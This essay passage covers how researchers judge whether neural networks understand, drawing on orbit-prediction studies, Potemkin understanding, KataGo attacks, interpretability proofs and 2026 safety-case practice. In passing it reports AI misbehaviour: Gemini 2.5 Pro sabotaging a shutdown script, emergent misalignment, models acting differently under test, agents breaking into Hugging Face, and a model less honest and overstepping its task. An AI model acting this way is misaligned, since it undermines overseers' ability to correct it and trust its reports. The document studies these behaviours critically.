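Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as a falling apple.

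The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even for solar systems outside its training data. Its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five sets of simulated galaxies and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance between the planet and the sun. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

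This comparison was slightly unfair to the transformer. A planet's mass m cancels out of the equation for its own motion around a sun of mass M:

ma = GMm / r², so a = GM / r²

A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by showing the network two correct forces from each orbit in the test. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the motion of each body reveals the mass of the other. The formula was then F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong.

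A smaller test used three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and most of their answers were poor. All three could presumably have recited Newton's law, so being able to state a rule doesn't guarantee that a system will use it where it applies.

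Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the failure depended partly on how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that symbol 3,000 is next to symbol 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise so that the networks would learn to recover from small mistakes.

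They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet that moves from 10 to 12 would next reach 14 if nothing pulled on it. If the pull changes its position by −0.5, it will reach 13.5. A network given a hundred past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used simple probes to see which quantities they could read from each network, and the table gives approximate R² values.

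| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same kind of network can learn something like Newton's laws or something like Kepler's. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Anyone who judged the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that did not represent the force.

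Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents the force internally would cope better with situations unlike its training. They didn't alter that representation to see whether the network's predictions changed, as Li and Nanda did for Othello, so it isn't certain that the network uses what the probes found. All their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so neither network could learn what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy, which Newton's law can predict.

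### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers often test whether students understand a concept by asking for a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, so one good question can expose the mistake. If language models can go wrong in ways that people don't, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand the concept.

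"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it. They were wrong about whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it agreed that the words did not rhyme.

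In another test, the models produced examples of a concept and later judged whether their own examples were correct. The researchers scored inconsistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means random answers. GPT-4o scored 0.64, but o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.03.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. They print examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyming example is convincing. But some other tasks involved judging whether internet forum posts showed psychological biases, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel.

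The seven models are now old. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, looked for a related gap in 12 newer models. They asked for calculations about steel beams and spinning disks, including some impossible designs in which the beam would already have collapsed or the disk would have burst. They separately tested whether each model could calculate the limit.

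Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it calculated the limit very accurately every time it was asked. One beam would collapse at 1.701 times a reference load, but the design called for 2.211 times, 30 per cent more. Opus 5 wrote that the load was above the limit, but still gave a value for the bending left after unloading and marked the problem "solved".

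Some of these failures can be explained by how the questions were asked. Each problem asked for four quantities under a single label, and three of the four still had correct values. The description of the beam's support was also ambiguous, though clarifying it raised Opus 5's score only to 4 out of 20. When Yang and Wang asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible design in a new set, including those it accepted when it had to give a full answer.

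Opus 5 has the relevant knowledge about beams but doesn't apply it to every question that calls for it. It would be odd to conclude from this that it doesn't understand when beams collapse. The best current models no longer fail in this particular way, but some only slightly older ones still do.

### The weakness of the Go programs

The Go program KataGo had a similar gap, misjudging ring-shaped groups of stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues developed an attack that won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

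KataGo failed to apply one of the first rules a beginner learns, that connected stones stay on the board as long as they touch at least one empty point. It nearly always applies this rule correctly to groups of other shapes. Other strong programs had the same weakness to some degree, so it wasn't an accident of one training run.

The obvious remedy was to train the programs on games like these. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of network. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but none held up against an opponent newly trained to beat it. If KataGo had learned a general rule about when groups die, a few examples of rings should have been enough to fix the problem.

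### Degrees of understanding

These results make a yes-or-no answer difficult. KataGo plays far better than any amateur but overlooks something that every amateur can see. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, proposes three grades of understanding instead, each tied to a kind of connection that researchers can look for inside a model.

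Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a single internal state that responds to the bridge's name, its description and its picture.

Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts. In a simplified picture, the model has a strong link from its feature for the bridge to its feature for San Francisco. That one link serves every way of asking where the bridge is, in any language, while Block's programmers would need a separate entry in their list for each. The Othello network's representation of the board is another example of this kind of understanding, and a more impressive one because the network updates it after every move.

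Principled understanding means having one compact method that connects many facts, as the modular addition network does.

Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking what kind of mechanism produces a given answer, rather than placing a whole model on this scale. The same language model may recite one passage from memory, guess at another from the words that usually go together, and work out a third from something like a principle. This approach fits the arithmetic studies well, since Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact rule for the last digit.

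The account doesn't answer Searle's objection that no arrangement of connections inside a program is enough for understanding. It also leaves out how widely a model uses the mechanisms it has. The Othello network tracks the board when choosing moves but uses that information less in new tasks, and Opus 5 uses what it learned about collapse to answer one form of question but not another. A fuller grading would include the range of questions over which a mechanism works, much as engineers record how far a spring can stretch before Hooke's law fails.

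### Comparing machines with actual people

People also hold wrong models and misapply concepts they can define. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube that lay flat on a table. The ball rolls off in a straight line, but many students, including some who had taken physics, drew a curve. Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, gave his students a test of simple questions about forces. One student asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught them or how she actually thought about these things.

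In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) thinks that critics of neural networks often forget such cases. He calls their mistake "anthropofabulation", or judging a machine or an animal against an inflated picture of what people can do. For example, critics point out that the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. They add that a child can learn what a new toy looks like from a single example.

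In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner replies that the child's single example is in fact many. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provide 6,000 or 7,000 different views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep. He estimates that the child has had tens of thousands of examples to learn from.

Buckner gives a similar account of images that fool networks. In a famous case, a change too small for people to see made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. But when researchers showed people meaningless images that networks had confidently labelled, people were good at guessing the network's choice from a list of labels. Buckner suggests that the network's label may describe what an image looks like, while people can also say what it is. This explanation fits the meaningless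 images better than the panda, which still looks like a panda to people.

Buckner's argument is a good reason to give people and machines the same test before saying that only machines fail it, and Mancoridis and colleagues should have done so. The argument is weaker against the orbit experiment, because Buckner explicitly leaves open whether networks can tell causes from correlations or apply what they have learned to very different tasks. Vafa and colleagues were testing those abilities.

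If a student and a network both get the ball's path wrong, neither has shown an understanding of motion, but how they go wrong may still matter. McCloskey thought his students shared a fairly consistent theory, in which a ball acquires a tendency to keep curving. If so, a teacher who knows the theory can predict their other mistakes, whereas nobody could have predicted that a network would produce a formula with two cosines for one galaxy and something else for the next. Other researchers, notably Andrea diSessa, think students' ideas about motion are a loose collection of fragments, and that different questions bring out different fragments. On that view, the students have more in common with the network than Mancoridis and colleagues assume.

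An examiner can apply a graded standard without first deciding whether human mistakes are more orderly than a network's. The examiner can give a student and a network the same questions about balls, orbits and springs, and see which ones each gets right and whether correcting one answer improves the others. Mazur's student would score well on the textbook problems and badly on the simple questions, and her teacher could say which part of mechanics she understood.

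## Setting the standard by the claim and the stakes

Mazur's student understood mechanics well enough to answer one kind of question but not another. Anyone who claims to understand a trained network likewise needs to specify what the understanding is for. The commenter on Soares's essay who questioned the link between safety and compact programs had two purposes in mind: building a network that generalises well, and rewriting one as an efficient program. An engineer could be good at the first without being able to do the second, which requires detailed knowledge of the algorithms, knowledge of the problems the network's environment will pose, and the ability to search for better solutions.

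### Control through the training data

Another critic thinks people overrate knowledge of a network's insides, because developers control networks mostly through data. Engineers can't steer a rocket's exhaust once the fuel is burning, but they can get the exhaust they want by changing the rocket. Similarly, a developer who edits a finished language model's weights by hand will struggle to get the behaviour she wants, but she can get it fairly predictably by training on suitable examples. The critic predicted that every language model that plays chess well would turn out to have been trained on a lot of chess. They also expected developers to keep using training to change models even if tools for looking inside became 20 times better.

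One reply compared a network to a car. To find out how a car performs, someone should drive it and measure its turning circle, but also look under the bonnet and at the roads where people will drive it. On this view, studying a network's parts is one way to find out how it generalises from its data.

Training data can also have effects that are hard to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The researchers had a great deal of control over the model's behaviour through the data, but they had to run the experiment to learn which detail mattered.

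### Five claims and the evidence for them

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer customers and issue refunds. An engineer who says she understands the model could be making any of five claims.

She may claim only that she can predict what it will do with ordinary requests. For that she needs a random sample of such requests and a way to check the model's decisions. If the model fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent when

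n ≈ 3/p

so 3,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. She doesn't need to know anything about how it decides.

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, describes a similar case with programs that read brain signals to move a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple formula that wrongly assumed that neurons' preferred directions were evenly spread. Later programs predict movements better, but it is harder to see how they work. A patient who wants to pick up a cup should prefer the later programs, but a neuroscientist may learn more from a simpler one.

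The engineer's second claim might be that she can predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of request, such as a scam that nobody has tried yet. Her sample of ordinary requests is weak evidence for this. Better evidence would be predictions she writes down before the model is tested on requests chosen by someone else, including some where she expects it to fail. They should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that the model will treat each new request like the most similar old one. She could base her predictions on the model's parts or on its training data.

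Third, she may claim that she can repair a fault. She needs to find a cause she can change, then show that the fault is gone in cases she didn't use for the repair and that nothing else has broken. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. They read the model's written reasoning and varied its instructions, without needing to look at its weights, and found that it complied when told clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

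Examining a model's internals sometimes helps. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied models with the fault that Betley's team had found. They identified a pattern of internal activity that made harmful answers more common when they strengthened it and less common when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred good examples was then enough to restore normal behaviour. Although this training made the repair, the researchers learned what had gone wrong from the internal pattern, which they could also check afterwards.

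The fourth claim is that the model is safe enough to release. If a failure would be very costly, the company may need to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, which would take about three million tests without a failure. Even those would not be enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if customers search for its weaknesses as the Go researchers did with KataGo. The engineer then needs an argument that covers situations she has not tested. She could argue that the model wouldn't do serious harm. Or she could argue that it couldn't, perhaps because the payment system rejects any refund above £50, and this argument requires no knowledge of the network.

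Finally, she may claim she could rebuild the model by hand. The evidence is the program she writes, which anyone can run. If she also says the program works as the model does, she has to use interventions to show that their steps match. Few companies need this ability to handle refunds. It matters more to people who want to replace networks with code they can prove things about.

Good evidence for one claim may be poor evidence for another. A record of three thousand refunds handled without error is little help in repairing a model, and fixing one fault doesn't show that the model has no others.

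### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use proofs to measure how much an explanation contributes to a claim about performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

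A researcher who knows nothing about a network can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. To shorten the proof, she has to know something about how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that these networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the numbers they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

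A proof can skip most inputs because the network forms a weighted average of what it copies from each position. In the input (5, 12, 40, 9), for example, a mixture of 5 and 12 can't pull the answer away from 40 more strongly than the worse of the two would alone. So the proof only needs to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues saved much more work by storing and reusing intermediate results. Even shorter proofs treat small parts of the network as simpler than they are and assume the worst case for the resulting error.

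The table gives approximate amounts of arithmetic and the average accuracy that each proof guaranteed.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Simplify further, using what varies little in the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify further, without using it | 2 million | 34.9% |

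The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs lose much more accuracy. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of arithmetic, but the one that uses more knowledge of the network guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size. The guarantees tended to be higher for networks in which this was closer to the truth.

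Small unexplained parts are the main obstacle to a proof. Suppose that 10,000 of them can each shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they act independently, their combined effect will usually be around 10 or less, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total effect of 1,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst case was so much larger than the real error that the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

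*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it. Wilson Wu and colleagues used it this way in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), for networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Explanations from two earlier papers led to no useful guarantee, but Wu and colleagues' own explanation led to one for a little under half of the networks they trained. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a part of the transformer that Gross and colleagues had left out, using a network that adds numbers as on a clock face.

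These proofs also depend on an exact definition of success. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of "does not mislead the customer". A guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy does not identify the 5 per cent of inputs on which the system might fail, and safety may depend on those inputs.

### Explanations that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center, whose small networks came up earlier, avoids the worst-case problem by asking for good estimates instead of proofs. In its 2025 progress update *Competing with sampling*, it compares an explanation with the obvious alternative, which is to run the network on random inputs and count. If the true accuracy is p, the typical error after n runs is

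√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, estimating its accuracy from 1,000 runs gives an error of about 0.7 percentage points, and making that error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs. The Center wants a method that works from the network's weights and an explanation of them, and that does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing.

An explanation that can match counting is useful because counting works badly for rare events, where the explanation may still give a good estimate. Suppose a model does something harmful only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds on one input in 1,000. If they are independent, both hold on one input in a million. Someone who runs the model on 10,000 inputs has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the harmful behaviour. But she will see each condition about ten times, so if she knows the mechanism,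 she can multiply the two frequencies and get roughly the right answer. If the conditions tend to occur together, her estimate will be too low, and a better explanation would have to include that fact.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimating how often each model would produce particular words that it hardly ever produced. A method that modelled the network's internal activity did better than plain counting. But so far such explanations haven't beaten the best alternative, which is to sample inputs likely to produce the word and then correct for how unusual those inputs are.

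The Center's test also measures something slightly different from a person's understanding. An explanation could be long and unreadable and still give excellent estimates. Such an explanation would be enough to vouch for a model, but it wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know which part to repair.

### How high to aim

Researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation of a large network is worth pursuing. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set the most demanding standard, mathematical proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that testing can't protect people from AI systems much smarter than humans, because such a system could find any gap the testers missed. A proof has no such gaps, provided its assumptions are true. They propose training a neural network on a task, then using other AI systems to extract what it learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and search for a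 proof that the code meets its specification. People wouldn't have to follow the code or the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines, which people can understand, can confirm that every step of the proof is valid.

This plan needs symbolic enumeration but not a human reader. Its weakest point may be the extraction. Tegmark's own group managed it for about half of its 62 simple tasks, and a language model is far larger. Andrew Dickson raised another problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about a formal model of the world, and for many dangers nobody has a good enough model. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, people would first have to define which molecules harm a human body. Tegmark and Omohundro could rightly answer that proofs about narrower matters, such as who can run a program, would still be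 valuable, but that is a more modest goal than the one they proposed.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse networks, also wants to understand networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares this with debugging. A programmer can sometimes make a bug go away by trying things at random, but she can't be sure it won't return in another form unless she knows the cause. He worries that methods that rely on how today's models happen to behave will stop working on later ones. He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding by checking whether their circuits are getting smaller while still accounting for the behaviour.

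By contrast, Neel Nanda, who worked out the adding network, no longer puts complete reverse engineering first. His team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given this up as its main goal. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task where it can measure success, and tries the simplest methods first. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into features. In the team's tests, a simple probe detected harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind better than those features did. Nanda and colleagues think researchers can easily convince themselves that they are making progress if they have no practical task to check against.

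Gao's worry is a fair reply to this, since a task that people can measure today may not resemble the problem they face later. But his own measure has the same weakness, because finding small circuits for simple behaviours may be poor preparation for explaining how a model plans a week's work.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further than Nanda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a society, and that people can't expect to explain their behaviour from the bottom up. A terabyte-sized model may not compress into anything a person could grasp. They cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The researchers found parts of the model that pick out the correct letter in multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when they replaced A,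 B, C and D with random letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to look for patterns across the whole network that correspond to something like honesty, and to strengthen or weaken them.

The comparison with weather supports less than it seems to, because meteorologists explain storms causally, by pressure and temperature, even though they can't follow every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own method also works by intervention. Someone who finds a pattern for honesty and shows that the model lies more without it has met Woodward's minimum condition. Hendrycks and Hiscott object mainly to explaining large systems through very small parts and to symbolic enumeration. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs such enumeration, and so does Gao's, in a looser way.

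Much of this disagreement arises because these people want to support different claims. Nanda's team wants to find and repair faults in current models, and simple tools are often enough for that. Tegmark and Omohundro want to vouch for systems that might be working against the people who test them. The two sides still disagree about whether partial explanations are enough to vouch for such a system, and nobody has yet had to find out. The pragmatic side has not shown that its methods would still work on such a system, and the ambitious side has not shown that its own will be ready in time.

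### What developers now accept

Developers have started to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures kill people have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, which is different from explaining how it works.

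OpenAI adopted the idea after a summer in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

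The guidelines cover how the model learns, how well its surroundings contain it and how people monitor it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove or penalise opportunities to cheat for a higher score, track whether models recognise tests, and keep records that agents can't alter. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, since a model scored on its reasoning might learn to hide what it intends. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that a second team member must write a dissent looking for holes in each safety case, and that any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers must look for the root cause with experiments that change or repeat parts of the training.

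So OpenAI asks for a causal explanation after a failure but not before a run, when it relies a good deal on barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend, and therefore trains frontier models without live internet access. The company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. As models gain more access, the argument that they are safe has to depend more on their own behaviour.

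OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company gathers evidence about that behaviour. It uses fixed tests for known faults, observes models in training and real work, and has other AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, but it accepts that it can't put a model in every possible situation. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what people had feared. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help OpenAI choose between two models, but they were less reliable for estimating how often either would misbehave. OpenAI leaves open how well any of these measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations.

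In November 2026 OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to its models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that another, Apollo Research, will assess about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

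- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The evaluators need different evidence for each of these. For the first, they have to know how training data and scores shape behaviour. They can check the second by testing, and the third from records if the records are complete. The fourth is a what-if claim about something that may never have happened, so a clean record can't establish it. They would have to produce subversive models on purpose, or find out how reasoning in a model leads to action. None of the four requires anyone to write out the model's algorithm.

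### Whether developers can choose an easy standard

If the standard depends on the purpose, a developer can choose a purpose that suits the evidence it already has. It could test a model on ordinary requests, say it understands the model well enough for ordinary use, and sell it to people who will use it for something else. A fixed standard such as Soares's hand-written programs makes this harder.

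Some of what OpenAI has done supports the suspicion. The Greek news site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that the company wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. It would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures can't easily be compared between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A developer that chooses both the threshold and the measure could probably stay below the threshold for longer than it should.

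Outside evaluators can help only as far as their agreements allow. thezvi points out that OpenAI's chief executive had promised them the same access as employees, and that the November agreements give them less. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, says the company doesn't take enough care as it hurries from one launch to the next.

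A standard that a developer sets for itself can, however, sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor in the company's own tests. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less honest about what it had done and more willing to go beyond its task without asking. But OpenAI could have released the model anyway, and outsiders would have had little information to judge that decision by.

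The best protection is to settle the claim before collecting evidence, and to let someone other than the developer decide how strong the evidence must be. Drug regulators do this by requiring companies to register what a trial will measure before it starts. For the refund model, the company might have to state that the model will work without supervision, that strangers will try to cheat it, and that no single mistake can cost more than £50. An outsider could then judge whether 3,000 clean tests are enough. If the company later raised the limit to £50,000, it would be making a new claim and need new evidence.

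A single strict standard would not remove the need for such judgements. If regulators required a hand-written equivalent of every model before release, no developer of large language models could comply, so the rule would amount to a ban. Soares would accept such a halt, and there are serious arguments for one, but they concern how dangerous the models are. The same rule would also block a model that only suggests chess moves, where the worst a mistake could do is lose someone a game.
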